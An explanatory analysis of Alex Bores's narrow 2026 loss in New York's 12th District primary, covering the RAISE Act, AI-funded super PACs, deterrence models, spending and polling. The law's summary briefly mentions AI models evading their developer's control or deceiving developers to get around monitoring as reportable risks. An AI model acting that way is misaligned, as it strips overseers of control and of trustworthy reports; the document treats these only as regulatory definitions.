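# What Alex Bores's Loss in New York's 12th District Signaled for AI Regulation in the 2026 Midterms

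## The race, the New York AI law and the rival super PACs

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, narrowly lost a primary for a seat in Congress on June 23, 2026. He and state senator Andrew Gounardes had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI systems. Two networks of political committees, both with money from people in the AI industry, fought over his candidacy. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) put the cost of the fight at $27 million. In *Mamdani and AI industry flex political power in New York*, Bedayn and Beaumont (2026) expected on the day of the vote that the result would give some measure of each faction's political strength.

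New York's 12th Congressional District covers upper and midtown Manhattan, and its Democratic representative, Jerry Nadler, is retiring. It is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic districts in the country, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Each party chooses its nominee for the November election in a primary, where only registered members of that party can vote. The district is what political professionals call a safe seat. Democrats are so far ahead that the November winner is predictable before any outside group spends money, so the real contest is the Democratic primary.

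A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Its ads can praise or attack a candidate by name. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but both networks in this race pair their super PACs with a politically active nonprofit, which usually does not have to report its donors.

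### The candidates

Eight Democrats ran, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in technology for nearly a decade before entering politics, including four years at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. He says he quit over its work for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. He won his Assembly seat in 2022. Much of his support for Congress was typical for a New York progressive, and his backers included the state AFL-CIO and the teachers' union, according to *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026). But three quarters of his campaign donations came from outside the state, many from wealthy AI safety advocates, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported in February.

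Micah Lasher, his main rival, also sits in the Assembly. Lasher once worked for Nadler and for the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both endorsed him, as did many of the district's Democratic clubs. He also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so a voter who cared only about AI safety could have picked either man without much regret. Brad Carson, the head of the network supporting Bores, acknowledged to Brown and colleagues a week before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way."

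Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of President John F. Kennedy, criticized Bores on different grounds. He called the RAISE Act "watered down" and told Bores that he was standing in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. The field also included George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking President Trump, and Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher. The network opposing Bores endorsed none of them. Gizmodo suggested that this was because Bores's strongest competitors did not share the network's views on regulation either.

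### What the RAISE Act requires

RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. It covers "frontier models," meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers," companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

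Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe in detail how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it keeps unreleased models from theft. The statute defines catastrophic risk fairly tightly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

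- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The company publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. About every three months, it also sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

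Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert the relevant authority within 24 hours. Incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law does not give private citizens a right to sue.

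The legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing all of it with text taken almost word for word from a weaker California law, SB 53, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. After a stalemate the two sides settled. Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it the following year, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Two other law firms' summaries, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cover most of the changes.

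| | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Spending on computing power | Revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
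| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the biggest loss because only that provision could have kept a model off the market. The revenue test also exempts well-funded companies that have little revenue so far. The final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

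Still, the sponsors got more than a copy of the California law. Hochul's proposal would have given companies 15 days to report an incident, and only required a report if the incident had definitely occurred. Legislators got the 72-hour deadline back, along with the new state office. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety." Schlossberg's "watered down" is also fair, because New York's law is mainly a disclosure law, somewhat stronger than California's but much weaker than the bill Bores first got through the legislature.

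### Who paid for the two networks

Leading the Future, co-led by Josh Vlasto, launched in August 2025. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. It had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The network works through a Democratic arm, Think Big, which paid for the ads against Bores, and a Republican one, American Mission. OpenAI has distanced itself from Brockman's support, so the common label "OpenAI's super PAC" is imprecise.

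Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, set up the rival network, Public First, a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, funds two allied super PACs. The Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy PAC, was the largest spender on Bores's side. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, but Carson has said it raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave it anything, and that its contributors include employees of OpenAI and Google.

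Anthropic announced its own gift, $20 million to the nonprofit, in February 2026. Transformer's report on the gift noted that federal law bars government contractors from donating directly to super PACs. A spokesman for the network told CNBC that the money could be used only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. By that account, none of it could pay for ads urging people to vote for Bores, either directly or through Jobs and Democracy PAC.

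That is the recipient's description, which outsiders cannot check because the donor list is undisclosed. A restricted gift can also free up other money for campaigning. The evidence supports saying that Anthropic partly funded the network as a whole, but not that it paid for the Bores ads. People with ties to the company did spend directly on the race. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, had supplied all the money a separate PAC had raised as of December 31, and that PAC began running ads for Bores in February. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million.

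### The quarrel over preemption

The two networks' stated positions differ less than their ads suggest. Both accept some guardrails, and they overlap on protecting children online. They mainly disagree about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject.

President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws in December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. His later National Policy Framework for AI called for preempting state laws, including those on AI development. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for challenge. Republicans in Congress had tried and failed several times to pass preemption, so in June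 2026 the state laws still stood, with no federal standard to replace them.

Leading the Future wants what Vlasto calls a "broad, national, consistent framework." He denies that the group opposes state laws as such, and cites its support for the final RAISE Act. The group had opposed the bill before it was amended, and it kept opposing Bores largely because he had pushed for the original version. Public First has defended state laws and fought attempts to preempt them. But Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach."

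The current disagreement, then, is about what Congress must enact before states lose the power to regulate AI, and how strong that law must be. In early June, The Nation (2026) took a more critical view, describing the race as a proxy war over whose version of AI regulation would prevail, with neither side wanting it to be "particularly muscular." That may understate the difference in Bores's case. In February he published an eight-point federal plan that went further than New York's law. It would apply the RAISE Act nationwide and restore the independent safety testing in the bill's original text.

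### From the pledge to primary day

- **November 2025.** Bores (2026), in *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, recalls a call on November 16 telling him that Leading the Future had made him its top target and would spend "millions" to beat him. Three weeks later, he writes, the figure became at least $10 million.
- **December 19, 2025.** Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
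- **February 2026.** Leading the Future's spending against Bores passes $1 million. Bores releases his federal plan, and Anthropic announces its gift to Public First Action.
- **March 27, 2026.** Hochul signs the amendments.
- **June 17, 2026.** Brown and colleagues put Think Big's spending against Bores at $7.6 million, and spending for him by groups with some Anthropic funding at more than $10 million.
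- **June 18, 2026.** Another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $5 million, starts its first ads for Bores, as reported by Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*.
- **June 23, 2026.** Primary day.

The ads against Bores criticized his years at Palantir and tried to tie him to the company's current work for ICE. This was an odd criticism from a group whose donors include a Palantir co-founder, and Nichols quotes Palantir employees who found it opportunistic.

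Bores made the attacks part of his pitch. In a June 16 article in The Nation, he presented the primary as a test that would show other politicians whether AI can be checked at all. He wrote that Leading the Future's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him, and that if they succeeded, "a chilling effect will sweep into every statehouse and every congressional office." He added that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI, though he named no one. A victory, he argued, would show that a candidate could run on the issue and survive the spending. Writing a week before the vote, he had good reason to make the stakes sound large, but he had also committed himself in print to what a defeat would mean.

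## How defeating one legislator could deter others

To have the chilling effect Bores warned of, his defeat would have to deter politicians far from Manhattan. The seat itself mattered much less, Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, argued shortly before the vote. She said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* that one junior member was "not likely to have an enormous impact" on AI rules in the next couple of years. She thought a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates, and that whichever side won would use the result "as sort of a threat." Had Bores won, Public First could have used his victory to warn candidates who oppose AI rules.

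### From one attack to a dropped bill

For one primary to change lawmaking elsewhere, several things have to happen in order:

1. A well-funded group attacks the author of a bill it dislikes.
2. Other legislators conclude that the bill caused the attack.
3. The author loses, and they conclude that the attack caused the loss.
4. They expect the same treatment if they write similar bills.
5. They drop those bills, weaken them or never introduce them.

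Leading the Future made it easy to connect the RAISE Act with its attack on Bores. Fortune (2025) reported that the group promised at its launch to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them. When it named Bores as its first target in November, it cited the RAISE Act. Its first ad attacked the law, and its second, six weeks later, switched to Palantir and ICE.

Adam Billen of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety rules, said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that the first ad showed politicians what would anger the group behind the ads, and the second showed how dangerous that anger could be. He said the goal was to "scare other legislators into submission." Billen opposes the group, so his account is weak evidence of what its leaders intended. Vlasto said the group runs whatever campaign is "most effective." The two accounts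 could both be true, since an ad about ICE can be aimed at Manhattan voters and also serve as a warning to a legislator in Vermont.

Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, was watching the race. She is one of about 20 tech-focused state legislators who keep in regular contact. "It's terrifying," she said, though she added that the pressure had made them want to help one another.

Economists have modeled this kind of threat. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) examines what happens when "nasty" interest groups can threaten policymakers whose wish for reelection would normally lead them to good policies. It assumes that the groups would carry out their threats. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) drops that assumption. In its model, a pressure group asks a series of officials, one at a time, for a favor. It can punish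 anyone who refuses, but punishing costs money and earns nothing directly. "Tough" groups always punish, while "weak" ones would rather save the money. Officials cannot tell which kind they face, but they can see how the group treated everyone before them.

An official in the model gives in when

t ≥ m − pr,

where t is the payment on offer, m is what giving in costs the official, p is the chance of punishment and r is the harm it does. The more officials fear the group, the less it has to pay them. A single unpunished refusal exposes a weak group for good, so a weak group has reason to act tough while many officials are still to come. In a numerical illustration with ten officials, it would be certain to punish a refusal by any of the first six. After that it becomes less reliable, and it never punishes the last one. This would explain why a group might spend more on an early target than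 the seat is worth.

In the model, punishment always hurts, but in an election an ad campaign may do nothing. Legislators watching New York therefore had to learn both whether Leading the Future would spend the money and whether the money would work. The group spent $8 million, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, so its willingness to spend in this race was clear, but its effectiveness was still in question.

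A threat to spend against a legislator can also work without being carried out. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, give the example of a group that donates $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she withholds her support. In their model, this wins as much of her support as a $12,000 donation without a threat. They found patterns in donations to House candidates from 1984 to 1990 that fit the model. An election season with little AI-related spending could therefore mean that legislators considering AI bills feel no threat, or that the threat worked so well that none of them defied it.

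### Where the reasoning can fail

If Bores would probably have lost without the ads, his loss is weak evidence that they worked. He had several rivals, and The Nation reported that Schlossberg had led the early polls and that Bores and Lasher drew level with each other only later. By that account, the ads did not defeat a front-runner. Months earlier, an unnamed person familiar with AI election spending had predicted that the group could "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory."

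Spending in Bores's defense weakens the deterrent, because a legislator who expects to be attacked as he was might also expect to be defended. Bores's allies spent more than $18 million on ads for him, by Politico's count. Carson set up Public First partly to offer that reassurance, saying that people would naturally be scared of "a Death Star of $100 million." But a legislator could also reason that Bores had $18 million of help and still lost. Public First also cannot promise that much to every legislator who writes a state bill.

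A backlash would mean that the attack did not cause the loss, and may even have made it less likely. Michigan Public reported before the vote that the many ads and mailers seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, agreed that being named as a target had made Bores stand out from the other candidates. But he thought being targeted would still be a net negative if the group ran $2 million of ads against Bores and he lost. Candidates elsewhere may also find the benefit hard to repeat, because few districts have so many resident journalists.

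Lasher co-sponsored the same law and won, which makes it hard to argue that Democratic voters in the district rejected AI safety rules. Leading the Future aimed its campaign at Bores and not at Lasher, which also complicates the idea that supporting the bill caused the attack. Legislators who only vote for or co-sponsor an AI bill could reasonably conclude that the risk is small. A lead author has less reason to feel safe, because Bores still lost, and a legislator worried about keeping a job takes little comfort from being replaced by someone with similar views. Every bill needs someone to write it, so fear among lead authors alone can be enough to stop one.

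### The crypto precedent

Leading the Future's backers were copying a strategy that seemed to have worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The crypto industry spent a combined $134 million on elections that year, according to Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026). Its main vehicle was Fairshake, a super PAC with a Democratic affiliate, Protect Progress, and a Republican one, Defend American Jobs. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, are major donors to both networks. Most of the crypto groups' ads also avoided the subject of crypto, as Americans for Financial Reform noted.

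Fairshake's reputation came from four candidates' defeats. *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) provides the figures, and *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes the California race. AIPAC is a pro-Israel lobbying group with its own super PAC.

| Defeated Democrat | Crypto spending | Other forces in the race |
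|---|---|---|
| Katie Porter, California Senate primary | About $10 million against her | Adam Schiff, a rival Democrat, ran ads that lifted a Republican into second place |
| Jamaal Bowman, New York House primary | $2.08 million against him | AIPAC's super PAC started a month earlier and spent $9.87 million |
| Cori Bush, Missouri House primary | $1.41 million against her | AIPAC's super PAC started eight weeks earlier and spent $5.24 million |
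| Sherrod Brown, Ohio Senate general election | $40.13 million for his opponent, Bernie Moreno | A contested general election in a battleground state |

Fairshake took credit for Porter's loss, boasting that her alliance with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a crypto skeptic, had "ended her career in Congress." Fortune (2024) reported that when Porter blamed billionaires for her loss, a spokesperson for one of the crypto super PACs thanked her. Fairshake's spokesman also took credit for Moreno's victory, according to Common Dreams, and Republican Senator Tim Scott later said that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate.

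Whether the ads caused the defeats is much less clear. In California's primary, the top two candidates advance regardless of party, and Schiff wanted to face a Republican in November. Polls a week before the vote already showed Schiff and the Republican, Steve Garvey, competing for first place. Dennis Kelleher, who heads a financial watchdog group that often opposes the crypto industry, was "extremely skeptical" that the ads had any effect. A spokesman for a committee that backed Porter thought they "probably contributed a significant amount." Porter finished below her polling, which is equally consistent with late damage from the ads and with Schiff's strategy.

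Fairshake entered the Bowman and Bush races late and spent a fraction of what AIPAC did. An effect on the result is most plausible in Ohio, simply because Fairshake spent so much there, but those claiming one are Fairshake itself and the winner's party.

Some crypto insiders told Mueller that this was deliberate. One person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations said it had entered races it thought might be sure things, "largely to get the headline." Fairshake's spokesperson called the account "all BS." Mueller also found that AIPAC had spent in 61 of the 65 races Fairshake's groups entered. But AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year, so a lot of overlap was inevitable. Fairshake spent earlier and far more than AIPAC in a few close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington.

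Porter is also an odd example of a candidate punished for a policy position, since according to Mueller she had taken no real position on crypto. The advocacy group Stand With Crypto had given her an "F" partly for a vote in a committee she did not sit on. Threats work best when politicians can stay safe by keeping quiet, but Porter's silence had not protected her.

Even so, the votes that followed in Congress looked like success. In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 102 House Democrats who voted for it. The Clarity Act, a broader crypto bill, won 78 Democratic votes, more than double the number expected. Most House Democrats had rejected pro-crypto legislation the year before. The Clarity Act then stalled in the Senate,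 where the Banking Committee did not advance it until May 2026 (Axios, *GOP to crypto*, 2026).

Ferguson and colleagues tested what predicted the Democrats' votes on the GENIUS Act. Each additional $1,000 of crypto money was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting yes, which compounds to roughly 20% higher odds for $100,000. Members who had won narrowly were no more likely to vote yes than those who had won by wide margins. This is some evidence against fear as the explanation, since members in close races had the most to lose from an attack. However, Fairshake also targeted Democrats in primaries, where a wide general-election margin offers no protection.

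The study cannot distinguish fear from gratitude, or rule out that donors gave to people who already agreed with them. The politics had also changed, since most Democrats in 2024 were following a Biden administration that opposed the bills, and that administration had left office by 2025. Noosphere also argued that a Democratic House majority would be far less likely to help an industry that had spent millions defeating Democrats.

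Billen believed the crypto campaign had scared Democrats off the subject for good. Bores thought AI would be different, because "people don't really think about crypto unless they are in the industry." Public First also had no equivalent in 2024.

### What one loss should change

How much a legislator in another state should learn from Bores's defeat depends on how likely Bores was to lose without the ads. A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why. Suppose the legislator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that attacks like this one work. If they work, a candidate in Bores's position loses 75% of the time. If they have no effect, the candidate still loses 60% of the time because the field is crowded.

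Now picture 200 such races, half in a world where attacks work and half in a world where they do not. The candidate loses 75 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, which makes 135 losses. Attacks work in 75 of those 135 cases, or about 56%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.56

The loss should therefore raise the legislator's estimate of the chance that attacks work from 50% to 56%, which is hardly a reason to drop a bill. A Bores win would have been more informative. Candidates win 25 races if attacks work and 40 if they don't, so a win would have lowered the estimate to about 38%.

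Defeating a strong candidate is better evidence that a group's attacks work. Suppose a popular incumbent would lose 10% of the time without an effective attack and 40% of the time with one. A legislator who was 50% sure that the group's attacks were effective should be 80% sure after seeing that incumbent lose. A group that wants to prove its power to careful observers should therefore pick opponents who are hard to beat. If the observers are careless, it can look just as powerful for less money by picking likely losers, which is what the insiders accused Fairshake of doing.

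### What an AI bill could cost its author

A legislator who is sure that attacks work must also consider how likely one is. The expected increase in the legislator's chance of losing from writing the bill is the probability that the bill brings an attack, multiplied by how much an attack would raise that chance. The effect of an attack depends on how many votes it would take away and how many the legislator can lose and still win.

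Suppose, again for illustration, that an attack takes 3 points off a candidate's margin and results vary around the expected margin in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points.

| Author's expected position | Rise in chance of losing if attacked | Expected cost if 5% of authors face an attack | Expected cost if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even race | 19 points | About 1 point | About 10 points |
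| 15-point lead | Under 2 points | Under 0.1 point | Under 1 point |

A bill's author who is in an even race and thinks an attack is unlikely runs about the same risk of losing because of one as an author who has a 15-point lead and thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack. In a safe seat, the relevant lead is the one in the primary.

The chance of an attack also matters far more here than anything legislators could learn from Bores's defeat. If a legislator's confidence that attacks work rises from 50% to 56%, the expected harm rises by only about a ninth, while halving the chance of an attack halves it. One person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico after the vote that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on this scale. The source was anonymous and the group could change its plans, but legislators who believed the claim would have had good reason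 to worry less after the primary than before.

Some legislators might even gain more support than they lose by sponsoring an AI bill. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported in October 2025 that Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, helped by wealthy supporters of AI safety. But he was running for Congress and had sponsored one of the best-known AI bills in the country. A state legislator seeking reelection with an obscure bill could not count on donors like that, though Leading the Future would probably also be much less interested in the race.

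## What the votes, polls and spending in the district show

Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9%), 4,303 more than Bores, who received 37,637 (34.9%). Schlossberg took 10.9%, Schwalbe 7.2% and Conway 6.1%, and three lesser-known candidates shared about 2%. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had switched to him.

About 107,900 people voted, compared with about 73,400 in the neighboring 13th District, where a sitting congressman lost his primary the same night.

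Lasher represents part of the Upper West Side in the Assembly, and Bores represents part of the Upper East Side. The district's likely voters are split about evenly between the two sides. In Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), a late-February poll of 608 likely voters, 48% said they lived on the East Side and 48% on the West Side. The primary vote only partly followed the candidates' home bases. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, but he also took many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected to go to Bores. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district and carried Midtown, Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

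### Who spent what

City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) also gives Politico's count of about $8 million spent against Bores and $18 million for him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's share of the support at roughly $13 million and counted $10 million for Lasher from a Bloomberg-backed super PAC. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings, has a breakdown by group from about the start of June.

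| Group | Main source of money | Purpose | Around June 1 | By primary day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $4.17 million | About $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | For Bores | $3.01 million | About $13 million for the whole network |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $1.90 million | About $5 million together with Dream NYC |
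| Dream NYC | Daniel Ziegler, at first | For Bores | $0.58 million | See You Can Push Back |
| Guardrails Alliance | Progressive groups | For Bores | None | At least $0.25 million |
| Super PAC for Lasher | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | Not in the tracker | About $10 million |

The $5 million figure for You Can Push Back and Dream NYC is a rough estimate. It is the $18 million total minus Public First's $13 million, and those two numbers are rounded and come from different outlets.

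Press totals for the race range from about $20 million to $39 million, mostly because reporters counted different things. Fortune (2026) counted $27 million of AI-linked spending on both sides. Subtracting Think Big's $8 million would leave about $19 million for Bores. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, counted more than $39 million from all outside interests, including Bloomberg, but attributed only "more than $20 million" to PACs funded by AI executives. That is close to the combined total for Leading the Future and Public First, so it probably leaves out Larsen's crypto money. Molly White's project Citation Needed tracks AI and crypto super PACs, so it excludes Bloomberg's.

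The date of a count matters just as much. Around June 1, Transformer put the total for the race at $9.67 million, little more than a third of the eventual AI-linked spending. National figures are also easily mistaken for local ones. In April Transformer listed $8.15 million from the "pro-innovation" super PACs, which covered races all over the country but resembles the final amount spent attacking Bores.

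Much of the spending came late. Think Big spent almost half of its $8 million in June. On the other side, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission on June 10 that it had spent $3.9 million for Bores. If NOTUS's figure of $13 million is right, Public First spent most of its money in the last two weeks, either through that PAC or elsewhere in the network.

Including Bloomberg's money, outside spending came to about $18 million to help Bores and about $18 million to attack him or help Lasher. It would therefore be misleading to say that the industry simply outspent Bores.

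The candidates' own budgets are another reason not to explain the result by spending. Conway had raised $6.6 million by June 3, more than anyone else in the race, and had spent $5.7 million of it. He got 6,588 votes, so he spent about $870 per vote. Lasher had raised $2.6 million, about $1 million less than Bores.

### What the ads were about

Think Big's ads tying Bores to Palantir and ICE ran in a district where 89% of the likely Democratic voters in Public Policy Polling's survey disapproved of President Trump. City & State (2026) reported in February that 5% of Bores's donations from inside the district came from current or former employees of Palantir, where he used to work.

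The ads for Bores mostly concerned the people attacking him. They accused "rightwing billionaires" of trying to buy the seat and praised him for "standing up to Big Tech." Wimbish reported that Guardrails Alliance spent its first $250,000 on two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted to stop him. Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in his favor, and evidence suggesting they were linked to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

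Bores argued that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI, even though Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Lasher and Schlossberg replied that Bores would be a puppet of the crypto industry because of Larsen's money. So by June, voters were hearing much more about who was funding the candidates than about what AI companies should have to do.

### The polls from February to June

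The earliest public polls date from February, eleven weeks after Leading the Future named Bores as its target. Several sponsors had a stake in the race. Leading the Future paid for a late-February poll by Schoen Cooperman, and Conway paid for one by GQR, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*. GQR's memo on its poll is titled *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). Dream NYC, one of the super PACs supporting Bores, sponsored the Public Policy Polling survey, according to *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*.

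Hart Research Associates' March *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) lists no sponsor. Honan's *Polling Results* (2026) reports that an April poll for the Grand Penn Community Alliance also included questions about rebuilding Penn Station. Emerson College Polling (2026) conducted its poll for the television station PIX11. The last poll, from AARP (2026), the organization for older Americans, covered only voters aged 50 and over.

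| Dates | Pollster and known sponsor | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| Feb. 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Feb. 26–27 | Public Policy Polling, for Dream NYC | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Feb. 25–Mar. 2 | GQR, for Conway | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
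| Mar. 9–13 | Hart Research Associates | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| Apr. 16–22 | Honan, for Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College Polling, for PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
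| May 27–June 1 | Siena, for AARP, ages 50 and over | 416 | 21% | 32% | n/a | n/a |

Samples this small have margins of error of about 4 to 6 points, and around 30% of voters were undecided in most of the polls. Sponsors and methods also seem to have affected the results. Of three polls taken at about the same time in late February, the two that his opponents paid for had Bores at 11%, and the one that his allies paid for had him at 20%. Comparing an opponent's poll with a friendlier one could make him appear to surge.

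### Did the attacks lift Bores?

After the vote, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that a backlash against the attacks had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes" of the seat, as quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A stronger version of this claim is that Bores was polling in single digits until the attacks made him known.

The polls cannot confirm the stronger version because none has a figure from before the attacks. Bores was in single digits in only one poll, at 9% in early February, when he had already been a target for months. Lasher was at 8% in the same poll.

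No AI super PAC was attacking Lasher, so if backlash to such attacks drove Bores's rise, Bores should have risen faster than Lasher. Two firms polled the race in both late winter and May. Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 12 in GQR's polls, while Bores gained 2 and Lasher 6 in Hart's. On average, the two candidates rose by almost the same amount, mostly as Schlossberg lost support and undecided voters made up their minds.

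The attacks probably made Bores better known, but early on they hurt his image. In his allies' own survey, conducted by Public Policy Polling, 55% of voters had seen, heard or read "a lot" or "some" about him lately. 56% described the tone as mostly negative and 9% as mostly positive.

Both late-winter polls that asked about the candidates' images produced the same pattern:

| | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|
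| Public Policy Polling: favorable | 25% | 25% |
| Public Policy Polling: unfavorable | 19% | 9% |
| Hart: positive | 37% | 37% |
| Hart: negative | 17% | 6% |

More voters had an opinion of Bores than of Lasher, entirely because more voters disliked Bores. A successful attack campaign would produce roughly that pattern at that stage.

In one contrary result from Hart's poll, Bores led among voters familiar with all four leading candidates, with 38% to Lasher's 24% and Schlossberg's 16%. These voters had followed the race most closely, and they preferred him despite having had the most chances to see the ads. But they were a small and unusual part of the electorate, and they may have followed the race because they already supported someone.

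The backlash argument is more convincing if the benefit came through donors rather than directly through voters. Public First and Larsen would have had little reason to spend so much on Bores if Leading the Future had ignored him. The attacks brought him $18 million of help and a national reputation. The polls do not show that the attacks won him any sympathy votes, but they cannot rule it out, particularly in June.

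### Why Bores lost

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Besides Nadler's endorsement, he had Hochul's and the backing of much of the West Side political establishment, The Forward reported. Of the four campaigns City & State compared in February, his had the highest share of donations from the district. A week before the vote, West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) noted that the West Side had won Manhattan's recent East-versus-West contests. In 2022, for example, after redistricting put both incumbents in the 12th, Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's longtime representative, who backed Bores this time.

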